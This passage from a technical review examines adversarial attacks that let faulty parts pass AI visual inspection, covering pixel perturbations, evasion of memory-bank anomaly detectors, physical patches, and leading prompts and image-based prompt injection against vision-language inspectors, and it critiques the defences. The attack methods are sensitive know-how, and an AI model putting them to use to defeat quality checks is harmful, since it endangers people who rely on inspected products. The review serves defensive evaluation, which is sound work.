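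The settings raise a second doubt. The paper lists a budget of 0.3 for PGD and 1.0 for FGSM on a scale from 0 to 1, about 10 and 32 times the usual 8/255. Anastasiou and colleagues describe the PGD images as noisy, with altered colours and "destroyed resolution". With an FGSM budget of 1.0, nearly every pixel would be fully black or fully white once the software trimmed the values to the valid range, and the part would disappear from the picture. A model that still classified these images correctly would have to be relying on the attack pattern, which FGSM calculates from the correct label. But the researchers describe the visible effect of FGSM as slight, so the listed setting may not match the images they show.

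The paper sets feature squeezing to 8 bits, or 256 levels, the same as an ordinary image file. If the soother tests used this setting too, the filter did little more than round each pixel value to the nearest level that such a file can store. DeepFool's changes would then have been so small that saving the picture normally would have erased them, and the recovery to 98% would be little evidence of the filter's strength.

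A stricter form of adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues proposed in 2018, creates new attacks throughout the training. It solves two problems at once:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each training image x, the inner part searches, usually with PGD, for the change δ that raises the loss most within the budget. The outer part adjusts the model's settings θ to reduce that worst loss. Each attack targets the model in its current state, so memorising old attacks is not enough. With ten PGD steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as many gradient calculations as normal. The finished model runs at its usual speed, which is an advantage on a line that allows only 50 milliseconds per region. However, it is protected only against the kinds and sizes of change used in training, and Zarras warns that adversarial training is less effective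 against new types of attack.

### Fasteners, circuit boards and other industrial tests

In *Evaluating the Impact of Cyberattacks on AI-Based Machine Vision Systems*, Tummala, Agarwal and colleagues attacked a model that sorts screws, bolts, nuts and washers before assembly. The model builds on EfficientNet-b0, a public pretrained network. FGSM lowered the model's accuracy and confidence. It also visibly skewed heat maps of the image areas that most influenced the model's classification. People shown the altered images still identified the fasteners with high accuracy.

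Tummala, Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest human checks. These would help with sorting errors, since anyone can tell a nut from a bolt, but they would help less with fine defects, which people often overlook even in untouched images. On a fast line, nobody can study a heat map for each part, but plants could send only doubtful cases to an inspector. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya tested such a rule on metal surfaces, with human review whenever the model's confidence was below 0.90 or its top two answers were less than 0.10 apart. The model decided only 33 cases (12%) alone and got all of them right. Its two errors went to a person. But those errors were accidental. An attacker can keep adjusting an image until the model is confidently wrong, and that image would skip review.

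Ghosh, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *SHIELD-PCB*, combined adversarial training with a filter that discards suspicious images. Their network recognises 20 types of circuit-board component, such as capacitors and resistors. They trained it alternately on normal images and images altered with FGSM. The filter is an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits data at random and treats points that end up alone after a few splits as unusual. They trained the filter on the network's internal features for normal images.

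The combined system classified most components correctly, but Ghosh and colleagues measured its accuracy only on images that the filter let through. The result leaves out the discarded images, each of which would mean a false reject or an extra manual check in a factory. The result also doesn't show how accurate the network would be on attacked images without the filter. As in the STAR study, the altered training images came from the original network. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks could still succeed.

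Neither study is about defects, since recognising a capacitor is a different task from finding a bad solder joint. *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (2019) came closer to the attacker's goal of making a faulty item pass, although it attacked design files before production rather than photographs of products. It examined a network that searches chip designs for hotspots, places where the pattern is likely to print badly. The researchers altered designs so that the network no longer reported their hotspots, both with full knowledge of the network and with only the ability to query it. Success rates were high, and retraining the network on altered designs showed promise as a defence.

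More recent work covers object detectors, which have to find a defect as well as name it. García, García and colleagues (2025) trained one on real images of defective laser welds, using pictures altered to interfere with both tasks. They also added random noise to the altered pictures to prepare the model for changing conditions in the plant. On the weld images, their method outperformed ordinary training variations and earlier forms of adversarial training. This is better evidence for factories than a test on household objects, but the method was partly meant to cope with natural variation, and success at that doesn't establish resistance to a determined attacker.

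### Checking first whether someone has altered the image

A plant can put a second model in front of the inspection model, used only to detect tampered images, instead of making the inspection model more resistant. Suspicious images go to a person or stop the line, and the rest go on to normal inspection. In *Machine Beats Machine*, Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) tried this on 1,194 images of a Philips shaver part, some of them altered with PGD.

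They described each image by the internal features of a pretrained network, by how often each shade of grey occurs, and by its structural similarity to a plain white picture. K-means, which groups data without using labels, separated altered from normal images perfectly with all three descriptions. Another grouping method, DBSCAN, worked well only with the similarity measure, where it misplaced at most one image. Yet two models trained on labelled examples performed hardly better than guessing. A model with labels should easily learn a difference that is obvious without them, so this result suggests a fault somewhere in the set-up.

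The PGD changes were also visible to the naked eye, and the researchers say they don't know whether the similarity measure would detect fainter ones. Their experiment therefore supports the idea of using the measure only as a check for visible tampering.

False alarms could be expensive too. If a tamper check wrongly flagged one normal image in 1,000, a station that takes one picture per part would stop 1,000 parts in a million. The Bosch station takes 36 pictures of each needle, so if the errors were independent, the same check would flag about 3.5% of needles, or 35,000 in a million.

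Two newer industrial studies look for tampering in the alpha channel, a fourth value that some image formats store for each pixel to set its transparency. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision*, altered only this channel, leaving the visible colours unchanged, and report substantial losses in defect detection. Their check compares the channel's distribution of values and its average squared difference with what is normal, and reached an AUROC of 99.8%. *An Integrated and Robust Vision System* (2025), a study of screw threads, uses a similar check and reports that its defences prevented more than 95% of the loss in mean average precision, a standard score for how well a detector finds and names objects.

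These results are impressive, but the attack is fairly easy to block. The alpha channel can only affect the model if the software passes it on or blends it into the colours. Inspection cameras don't need transparency, so the station can delete the channel, and the thread study recommends removing or masking it. The mismatch between what a person sees and what the model processes is harder to dismiss. Jiang and colleagues show a picture that a model that ignores transparency classifies as a C, while a person viewing it on a white background sees an H. If a plant's review screen and its model handle transparency differently, a human reviewer may check a different picture from the one the model classified.

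A more general approach is to test how stable a verdict is. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) first filters out images that look inconsistent, then makes random variations of the rest and measures how much the model's predictions change. The wrong verdict on an altered image often holds only for a narrow range of similar images, so small variations may reverse it. The paper tests the system on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures of everyday things. The extra computation could be a problem on a production line. The pharmaceutical line described earlier has to judge 60 patches in half a second, and ten variations of each would mean 600 model runs in the same time.

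### When the attacker knows about the defence

Most of the tests above calculate an attack on the unprotected model and then add the defence. This gives the defender an advantage that may not exist in practice. Engineers, vendors and intruders who can obtain the model can usually obtain the filter too, because both run on the same computer.

The linear model shows what they can do with it. Suppose that a smoothing filter F replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of its neighbours before the model calculates the score. Leaving out the constant, the score is then

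w · (Fx) = (Fᵀw) · x

where Fᵀ is the transpose of F, which moves the averaging from the image to the weights. The filter and the model together are just another linear model with new weights, Fᵀw. The attacker applies the same rule as before and lowers the score by ε times the sum of the new absolute weights. The filter helps only as far as it makes that sum smaller. It does so when neighbouring weights have opposite signs and partly cancel out, but those weights are also what allows a model to notice a hairline scratch. A stronger filter may therefore cause more accidental escapes even if nobody attacks.

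Real filters such as JPEG compression include rounding, which has no useful gradient, so attackers can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when they compute the image change. To get past a tamper check, they can search for an image that lowers both the anomaly score and the tamper score. This is harder, and the extra condition may force them to use a larger or less effective change, but we would need an experiment to measure how much harder.

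Defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the softened outputs of a first, is a well-known example of what happens without such a measurement. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, report that it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network and made the gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰. The gradients became too small for attacks that relied on them, but the harmful images still existed, and Carlini and Wagner later found them with attacks that avoided this problem. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) cites their work as a warning that many defences only appear to succeed because the tests were too weak, and treats simple image filters as partial protection.

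Chattopadhyay and colleagues find that no single defence covers all attacks, but a plant or its vendor can still test a particular system. The tester takes images of faulty parts that the station correctly rejects, alters only those, and calculates the changes against the complete system, including every filter and tamper check. The test should be repeated at several perturbation budgets, as *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) does for an anomaly detector up to 16/255, because a defence that works at small budgets and then suddenly fails may only be hiding its gradients. The main result is the share of those parts that now pass at the threshold in use. On the example line, the station normally catches 9,800 faulty parts a year and misses 200. If an attacker altered the images of all 9,800 and succeeded with only 10%, another 980 would ship,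 for a total of 1,180.

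## Evasion of systems trained only on good parts

Most of the attacks described so far targeted classifiers. To get a faulty part past an anomaly detector, an attacker only has to push the part's anomaly score below the threshold.

### How a memory-bank detector scores a part

Many anomaly detectors need almost no training. They keep a memory bank, a store of features taken from images of good parts, and compare every new part with it. PatchCore, which Ferrari and colleagues call a reference baseline for industrial anomaly detection, works this way. So does AnomalyDINO, which uses a newer public network called DINOv2 and needs only a handful of good images. Khan and Krawczyk attack a detector of the AnomalyDINO type in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*. It scores a part in four steps:

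1. The software resizes the picture and divides it into 1,024 square patches, each 14 pixels wide.
2. DINOv2 converts each patch into 384 numbers, its features, which describe shapes and textures. Nobody retrains the network for the factory's own parts.
3. For each patch, the detector finds the most similar patch in the memory bank and measures the distance between the two sets of features.
4. The detector averages the largest 1% of these distances, which here means about ten patches. The result is the image's anomaly score.

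In symbols:

a_j = min over m in M of (1 − cos(p_j, m))

s(x) = average of the largest 1% of a₁, a₂, …, a_N

Here p_j stands for the features of patch j, M is the memory bank, and N is the number of patches. The cosine equals 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction, so a perfect match has a distance of 0. Averaging only the largest distances keeps a thousand normal patches from diluting the effect of a small scratch.

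PatchCore uses only the largest distance. It also thins out its memory bank, which hundreds of good images would otherwise fill with near-duplicates. The version in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) divides the image into 784 patches and averages each patch's distance to its nine nearest neighbours in the bank, so that one odd entry has less effect.

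### How an attack hides a defect

Suppose the patches of an undamaged surface lie about 0.10 from the memory bank, and the threshold is 0.30. A scratch crosses 12 patches that lie 0.50 away. The ten largest distances all come from the scratch, so the part scores 0.50 and the station rejects it.

The attacker adjusts the pixels, within the perturbation budget, until the network's features for those 12 patches resemble the features of undamaged surface. If all 12 distances fall to 0.20, the part scores 0.20 and passes, although a person can still see the scratch in the image. The part would pass even if one patch stayed at 0.50, because the ten largest distances would average 0.23, which is still below the threshold. PatchCore would reject that image because its score is the single largest distance.

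PGD, the step-by-step attack described earlier, needs a gradient, and the search for the nearest stored patch doesn't provide a reliable one. As the pixels change, a different stored patch can become the nearest, which abruptly changes the best direction for the next step. Khan and Krawczyk avoid this with DistanceProbe, a small network that predicts a patch's distance directly from its features. They trained it on 50 good images that were not in the memory bank. Its predictions ranked patches in much the same order as the true distances, with a rank correlation above 0.85 in every product category. PGD then uses the gradient of DistanceProbe's prediction, computed back through DINOv2 to the pixels.

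They describe this as the first attack framework for memory-bank detectors. That claim is too broad, since *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025) had already altered images to change a nearest-neighbour score. The new element is the few-shot setting, where the detector learns from only a few good images.

The attack assumes full knowledge of the detector, but that may be easier to obtain here than for other models. Anyone can download DINOv2, so only the memory bank is private. A four-image bank could be fairly easy to approximate by buying a few good parts and photographing them under similar lighting. It is unknown how well an attack developed on such an imitation would transfer to the real station, but the losses in the chest X-ray study suggest that it would be weaker.

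### Why good parts alone are poor preparation

*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) explains why adversarial training fails when all the training images show good parts. The model can train on images of good parts altered to look faulty and learn to keep their anomaly scores low, which helps prevent false rejects. But it never trains on images of defective parts altered to look good, so it isn't trained to keep their scores high.

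In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) tried to make PatchCore more robust to attack without using any faulty examples. They replaced its network with one adversarially trained on everyday photographs, but this raised the AUROC under attack on MVTec AD only from 3.9% to 14.3%. They also added attacked images of good parts to the memory bank, which brought no improvement. This is probably because a patch's distance is the minimum over all entries in the bank, so an extra entry can shorten that distance but never lengthen it, and a larger bank can only make a hidden defect more likely to pass.

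COBRA, a method by Mirzaei and colleagues, instead creates the missing faulty examples by heavily distorting good images, for example by rotating them, erasing areas or pasting pieces in the wrong place. A second model checks that each distorted image differs from a good part. COBRA then uses adversarial training to push each good image and its distorted version further apart. When Khan and Krawczyk reran it on MVTec AD, it scored 89.1% without an attack and 75.1% under attack, but the attack budget was only 2/255.

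### PatchGuard

PatchGuard creates more local defects than COBRA and records their exact locations. It first locates the object to avoid adding defects to an empty background. A public pretrained network produces a heat map of the areas that most influence its classification. PatchGuard repeats this on versions of the image with harmless changes, such as slightly different colours, and multiplies the maps together so that only areas that stand out in every map remain.

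It then picks a point in such an area and draws a rectangle around it, between 5% and 30% of the image's width and height and tilted by up to 45 degrees. It applies strong distortions, such as warping or heavy noise, only to the pixels inside the rectangle. Because the changed pixels are known, every artificial defect comes with a perfect outline without anyone having to label it.

A vision transformer, a network that relates every patch of an image to the others, trains on the good images, the artificial defects and attacked versions of both. It scores each patch, and the five highest patch scores make up the image's score. An extra training term discourages each patch from relying on only a few others. Nafez and colleagues argue, partly from theory, that this makes the network harder to mislead.

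Training used ten PGD steps per image and testing used 1,000, at ε = 8/255. The table gives AUROC on MVTec AD, in per cent. DRAEM and GLASS are earlier detectors that also learn from artificial defects. PatchCore has no training of its own, so its right-hand columns show results for the version with the replacement network.

| Detector | Standard version, normal images | Standard version, attacked | Adversarially trained, normal images | Adversarially trained, attacked |
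|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1 | 3.9 | 92.3 | 14.3 |
| DRAEM | 98.0 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 19.2 |
| GLASS | 99.9 | 6.7 | 84.2 | 26.7 |
| PatchGuard | 94.7 | 12.9 | 88.1 | 71.1 |

Artificial defects alone don't make a detector robust. DRAEM and GLASS also use them, but scored below 30% under attack even with adversarial training. Without adversarial training, PatchGuard did little better than the other methods. When Nafez and colleagues replaced PatchGuard's transformer with a conventional network, the score under attack fell from 71.1% to 27.6%. It fell only to 62.0% when they used GLASS's artificial defects instead of PatchGuard's, and to 60.7% when they removed the extra training term. Careful placement of defects helps, but most of the robustness comes from combining a transformer with adversarial training.

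Scores also varied widely around the average, depending on the product. Under attack, PatchGuard scored 90.6% on toothbrushes, 54.4% on metal nuts and 43.2% on carpet. The carpet score is worse than guessing. On screws, PatchGuard was close to guessing even without an attack, at 55.4%.

For capsules, the AUROC was higher under attack (79.6%) than on normal images (71.8%). The attack can't have been the strongest possible, because leaving those images unchanged would have done more damage. The capsule result hardly changes the average, and other attack methods gave similar results, the lowest being 69.2%. Khan and Krawczyk's rerun gave roughly similar results, with 92.7% on normal images and 68.3% under a 20-step attack.

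PatchGuard is robust to attack, but it misses more faulty parts than PatchCore in normal operation. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the example line, with 0.5% of good parts rejected, PatchCore's AUROC of 99.1% means about 2,200 escapes a year, while PatchGuard's 88.1% means about 8,200. Even if PatchCore missed every faulty part during an attack and PatchGuard missed no more than usual, the attack would have to last for more than three-quarters of the year before PatchGuard let fewer faulty parts through.

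These figures are rough because they apply an average over 15 products to one imaginary production line. But the gap is wide enough that most plants would do better to keep the more accurate detector and protect the image link and the model file, since protecting them does not reduce accuracy.

### A defence for detectors with few images

Khan and Krawczyk's two-part defence keeps the accurate pretrained network and adds protection around it. Setting it up requires only the few images of good parts that the detector already uses.

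An attack fits its changes to the exact grid along which DINOv2 divides the image, so PatchShift moves the image by a few pixels to disrupt that alignment. It scores eight versions of each image, the original and seven with random shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction, and takes the median distance for every patch. FeaturePurifier is a small network that learns to turn the features of noisy or attacked images back into those of the clean originals.

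The table shows image AUROC in per cent for a detector with four good images per product, at ε = 8/255. VisA is a public image set that includes circuit boards and food, and MPDD contains images of metal parts. In the last column, the attacker knows about the defence and attacks through it, averaging the gradient over ten random shifts at each step.

| Image set | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | Attacker knows the defence |
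|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 97.5 | 25.8 | 76.2 | 67.1 |
| VisA | 91.2 | 24.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| MPDD | 78.7 | 32.1 | 59.4 | 55.4 |

The gain of about 27 points given in the paper's summary is for MPDD, and it is the smallest of the three. The gain was about 37 points on VisA and 50 on MVTec AD. The defence lowered performance on normal images by at most 2.4 points, far less than PatchGuard's adversarial training did. Both larger versions of DINOv2 that Khan and Krawczyk tried were less robust than the small one.

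This work is more convincing than the filter experiments in the previous section because it tests against an informed attacker. The informed attack removes about nine of the 50 points on MVTec AD and leaves the detector close to guessing on MPDD. On VisA, it does slightly less damage than the ordinary attack. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so a better-designed attack could probably lower these figures further.

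On MVTec AD under the ordinary attack, FeaturePurifier alone reached 78.4%, slightly more than the full defence, while PatchShift alone reached only 53.7%. PatchShift mainly helps to show where the defect is, and it requires eight runs of the network per picture. Leaving it out could be risky even for a plant that only needs a verdict, because its random shifts make the defence hard to predict, and the 78.4% was measured against an attacker who didn't know about the defence.

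Khan and Krawczyk train FeaturePurifier on the good images in the memory bank, including versions that an attack has altered to look faulty. It therefore learns to undo attacks that cause false rejects, but it isn't trained to restore a defect that someone has hidden. Adversarial training failed for these detectors because of the same gap. Much of the recovery in AUROC could come from good parts returning to their normal low scores while hidden defects stay hidden, and the AUROC alone can't show whether this is the case.

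### Why a collapsed AUROC is not an escape rate

In all these tests, as in most of the classifier experiments, the researchers altered both good and faulty images. Here they raised the scores of the good images and lowered those of the faulty ones, which can reverse the meaning of an AUROC result.

In a hypothetical example, a station rejects parts that score above 0.50, and every good part scores 0.20 and every faulty part 0.80. One attack raises the good parts to 0.90 and lowers the faulty ones to 0.70. The AUROC falls to 0% because every good part now scores above every faulty one, but no faulty parts ship because the station rejects everything. A second attack leaves the good parts at 0.20 and lowers the faulty ones to 0.40. The AUROC stays at 100%, but every faulty part ships because it now scores below the threshold.

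PatchCore's fall to 3.9% therefore shows that small changes can move its scores a long way, but not that 96% of faulty parts would pass. The scoring rule even suggests that false rejects are easier to cause than missed defects. An attack can raise a good part's score by making just one patch look abnormal to PatchCore, or about ten to AnomalyDINO, whereas hiding a defect from PatchCore requires disguising every patch the defect touches.

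Khan and Krawczyk's attack lowers the scores of the damaged patches in a faulty image but raises those of the undamaged ones, because they also want to test whether the detector can still locate the defect. This would hinder a real attacker, since the image's score depends on its most unusual patches, wherever they are, and the raised patches could get the part rejected anyway. Nafez and colleagues' attack also shifts patch scores in both directions. They describe an alternative that disguises the defect and leaves the rest of the image alone, and state that PatchGuard withstands it. That alternative is much closer to what someone shipping faulty goods would do, so its success rate would be more useful than the AUROC from the two-way attack.

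Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, measured the gap between AUROC and the catch rate on real production defects, without any attack. With one imaging method, a DINOv2 memory bank had an AUROC of 97.4% but caught only 70.7% of point defects (very small flaws) at a threshold that rejected 6.8% of good parts. PatchCore had an AUROC of 89.3% and caught 26.3%.

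The DINOv2 detector's catch rate also varied widely, from 45.5% to 87.9%, when Deng changed which good images were used to build the memory bank and set the threshold. Its AUROC varied by only about 0.6 points. The catch rate was measured on just 33 images of point defects, while the AUROC also covered other defects, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

Setting a reliable threshold also takes more good images than building a small memory bank. If a plant uses the highest score among n good images as its threshold, it can be 95% confident of rejecting no more than a share α of good parts when

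(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Deng calculates that a 1% limit on the false-reject rate requires 299 images, and the example line's 0.5% limit would require 598. A few-shot detector can learn from four images, but four are too few to support a low limit. The calculation also holds only if future good parts look like those in the sample, so a new lamp or material can invalidate it.

Malware research already measures the share of attacks that pass at a fixed threshold, which a plant would need to know. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) sets the threshold by the false-alarm rate and reports that every altered malicious sample passed an unprotected detector. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, an average of 9% of samples altered by 8/255 passed the best version trained against changes of that size. An average of 70% passed when that version had been trained only against changes of 2/255.

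### Inspection by vision-language models

Some newer inspection tools use vision-language models, which give written answers to written questions about a picture. They can inspect a product without any examples of it, but the wording of the question can also influence the verdict.

In *RobustMAD*, Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models small enough to run inside a factory. The best model correctly answered 76.6% of multiple-choice questions about defects in single images, but only 61.3% for products that require specialist knowledge, such as cables and circuit boards. In one example, a model correctly reported frayed copper wires when asked a neutral question, but described the same cable as clean and undamaged when asked to "confirm that there are no major defects".

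Arunan and colleagues treat this as careless phrasing rather than an attack, but anyone who can edit the station's standing instructions could do it on purpose, without calculating a gradient or altering an image. Those instructions need the same protection as the threshold setting. A neutral request to describe any defect and its location is also safer than a request for confirmation.

Text inside an image can also influence these models. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and Zhang (2026) hid written instructions in everyday photographs and changed the answers of GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, in up to 64% of attempts, without knowing the model's internal settings. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which misleading text still had an effect after it was printed and photographed again. Neither result comes from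 a factory, and an instruction that changes the description of a street scene may not hide a crack. Still, many products carry labels and printed codes, so text in an inspection image would not look out of place. An inspection station could mask the areas where print normally appears before the model judges the rest.

Calculated pixel changes also threaten detectors built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions and underlies many recent defect detectors. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), an attack with a budget of only 1/255 cut the AUROC of a CLIP system for spotting unfamiliar everyday objects from 94.7% to less than 10%. Researchers have since proposed defences that would suit a factory because they need no retraining and work while the model is in use. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a 2026 conference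 paper, examined six leading defences of this kind and found that all of them failed against basic attacks designed with the defence in mind.

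## Evasion by altering the part, the lighting or the camera's view

An attacker who can't reach the image file has to alter the object being photographed or interfere with how the camera forms its picture. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022), a survey, calls both physical attacks. Even without access to the plant's network, a supplier could put paint or a sticker on a part, and a maintenance worker could change a lamp or mark a lens.

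In a digital attack, the model receives exactly the pixel values that the attacker calculated. A printed pattern can be distorted by a printer that can't reproduce every colour, and then by glare, imperfect focus, sensor noise and a part that sits a millimetre out of place. These distortions can easily erase a change of eight brightness levels, but they don't always. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which slightly altered pictures still fooled a classifier after researchers printed them and photographed them with a phone held almost square to the page. Such pictures often stopped working when the angle or lighting changed.

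### Calculating one change for many views

Athalye and colleagues deal with this through expectation over transformation (EOT), which searches for a single change that works on average across many viewing conditions:

maximise over x′: E_t[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ · E_t[d(t(x′), t(x))]

In this formula, x is the original object or image, x′ is the altered one, and t is a randomly drawn viewing condition, such as a rotation, a dimmer lamp or a printing error. E_t is the average over those conditions. The first term rises as the classifier becomes more confident in y*, the answer the attacker wants. The second subtracts a penalty for visible difference, d, weighted by λ. At each step, the computer draws new conditions, applies them to the altered image and adjusts that image along the average gradient.

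To test the method, the researchers 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with surface patterns designed to make a classifier label the turtle a rifle and the baseball an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. It had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

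A pattern that must work under a wider range of conditions generally has to differ more from the original. In simulation, patterns for solid objects seen from many sides differed from the originals about 100 times as much as patterns for flat pictures did, by the paper's measure of colour difference.

In the linear model, small random shifts in the part's position act like the smoothing filter described earlier, because they average the weights of neighbouring pixels. If a painted dot is equally likely to land on a pixel with a weight of +0.0001 or on its neighbour with a weight of −0.0001, its average effect is zero. The attacker gets the full effect when the part always sits in the same place.

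### Patches, projected light and marks on the lens

Patches are the best-known physical attack. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) gave up on subtle changes and used a small, conspicuous pattern that draws the network's attention away from everything else in the picture. In symbols, with M equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere,

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ δ

where δ is the pattern and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The perturbation budget no longer applies, because the patch can take any printable colour. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) also describes camouflage textures, which cover an object's surface instead of one spot.

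Covering a crack with matching paint hides it from people as well as the model, and requires no calculation. A calculated patch, by contrast, can make the model miss a crack that people can still see.

Projected light leaves no trace on the part. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021) used an ordinary projector to throw a calculated pattern onto a real stop sign. The researchers had to compensate for background light, the object's reflectance and the projector's uneven response, all of which distort the pattern. This would be awkward to try at an inspection station, because the station's own lamps are bright and someone would have to mount a projector with a clear view of the part. *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* describes aiming a pulsed laser into a laptop camera pointed at a coffee mug. The researchers worked without room light,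 because a person would notice the beam most easily in the dark, so their test is weak evidence of how the attack would perform at a brightly lit station.

Marks on the lens affect every picture the camera takes. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that a printed sticker on a real camera made the classifier give the attackers' chosen wrong answer 52% of the time on average and reduced its accuracy to 27%. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) used a camera pointed at a screen to test a patch meant to hide one category of object from a detector without affecting the others. On an inspection line, the equivalent would be hiding one type of defect. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) uses a small scratch that resembles ordinary wear and produces a streak in the picture only when a bright, compact light shines through it.

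### A printed patch in a real room

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) measured how much less effective adversarial patches are in physical scenes than in digital ones. They placed a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and a few other objects on an indoor set, attacked YOLO detectors with patches printed on plain paper, and then simulated the same conditions digitally.

A patch measuring 7 by 7 centimetres made the detector miss the cup and the bottle entirely. A larger one cut the detector's confidence in the tennis racket from 0.92 to 0.13, but tilting that patch by 30 degrees brought the confidence back up to 0.77. Another patch, designed to work when placed beside the objects, stopped working when the picture was overexposed. Changing the brightness on the computer barely affected this patch, so the digital simulation did not reproduce the failure.

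These measurements appear to be the source of a widely available but misleading claim. *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems* (Amos, 2025), an article from the International Society of Automation, says that a system called MAGIC designed patches that fooled detectors "in real factory scenes", and that environmental factors cut patch success rates by up to 64% in field tests.

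In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) used language-model agents to design a patch for a given scene, choose where to place it and check the result. All the scenes relate to driving, including car-camera pictures, a bus stop, a road beside a college and a parking area, and none shows a factory. In digital tests, the average success rate ranged from 79% to 91% across six scenes, and the 64% figure does not appear in the paper. For the physical tests, the paper gives individual examples but no success rate, and the detectors were generally less confident.

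MAGIC's patches also make a detector report a stop sign where there is none. On most inspection lines, a falsely detected object would be treated as a defect and cause a false reject. But at a station that checks whether a component is present, a patch could cause an escape if a screw is missing and the detector mistakes the patch for it.

The 64% matches a result in Schack and colleagues' paper, but there it measures how far a simulation overstated the patch's effect in one tabletop scene, not a drop in success rate. Under a coloured lamp, the detector scored 0.40 in mean average precision despite the patch. In the closest digital imitation of that lighting, it scored 0.14, roughly 64% lower.

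### Fixed conditions help both sides

An inspection station removes much of the variation that spoiled Schack and colleagues' patches. Engineers keep the lamp, exposure and camera angle constant because the model requires it, and this also preserves the conditions for which an attacker designed a patch. With fewer conditions to plan for, the attacker can use a smaller change. The defects still vary, however, and a pattern calculated to hide one scratch may not hide another in a different place.

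The same regularity makes a foreign mark easier to notice. *Anomaly Unveiled* (2024) treats adversarial patches as outliers because their pattern differs so much from the rest of the picture. If a sticker hides a scratch but lies even further from the memory bank than the scratch did, the part becomes more likely to fail. Every piece of the sticker, including its edges, has to resemble a good surface. A sticker that does this is more or less a cosmetic repair, and matching paint might have been enough. A calculated pattern could in principle look strange to people but normal to the network, though it would still have to work once printed.

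This protection depends on a simple scene. *AutoDetect* (2025) tested industrial anomaly detectors on everyday photographs containing small adversarial patches, and PatchCore did no better than guessing. The paper notes that such detectors were built for a limited set of objects against plain backgrounds. A bare metal part in a fixture fits that description quite well, but a box covered in labels much less so. The protection also doesn't help a plant whose only model is an object detector trained on known defects, since that model may not detect a kind of mark that was missing from its training data.

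Some researchers try to remove a patch from the image before the model processes it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on photographs of 30 kinds of printed patch, taken at different light levels, distances and angles, and found that two defences, LGS and NAPGuard, effectively eliminated the patch. LGS smooths areas with suspiciously strong fine detail, so on an inspection line it could also smooth away real scratches. A simpler option for a plant is to reject any part with an unexplained mark.

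An attacker who uses patches also has to know which parts to treat, a problem that digital attacks can avoid. On the example line, only 10,000 of a million parts are faulty. Without a separate inspection system, the attacker would have to mark all million parts, including 990,000 good ones. If the mark caused just 1% of the good parts to fail, false rejects would rise by about 9,900 a year, to three times their normal level, and someone would probably investigate. This isn't a problem for a supplier who knows that a whole batch is bad, or for an employee with access to the reject bin, where the station has already put most of the faulty parts. But that employee could just move those parts to the good bin.

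An attacker who changes the lighting or marks the lens avoids the sorting problem because the change affects every part. The change also affects every test part, so a plant that regularly runs a known faulty part through the station has a good chance of discovering it.

### No published test on real inspected parts

No one appears to have published an experiment in which they physically altered real industrial parts, ran them past an inspection camera and counted how many faulty ones passed. The soother tests altered image files, as did Jiang and colleagues' work on screws, welds and circuit boards. *An Integrated and Robust Vision System* notes that most attack research uses general image collections and pays little attention to what industrial inspection requires.

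The closest substitute for a study of inspection systems comes from retail. In *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) attacked models that identify groceries from photographs. Their main dataset covers 200 products, each photographed alone from four directions, which is fairly close to an inspection set-up. The patch took up less than 0.4% of the picture, and the team optimised it for different views and lighting. They also report successful attacks on the shopping platforms Taobao and JD. However, they aimed to make a model name the wrong product, which is different from hiding a small flaw. Groceries also normally carry stickers, so a patch on one attracts little suspicion.

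One likely reason for the gap is the effort that physical tests require. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) used simulation in *PADetBench* to compare 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors, because real experiments are laborious and their conditions are hard to control. Physical tests should be easier in a factory, where the inspection station already holds the camera and lamps still and handles parts automatically. Amos recommends sending parts with printed adversarial patterns through a new line during acceptance testing. This is sensible, but patterns copied from the internet could make a vulnerable line appear safe. Schack and colleagues' patches worked only on the detector they were made for, so a useful test needs patterns calculated for the station's own model.

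### More angles and other wavelengths

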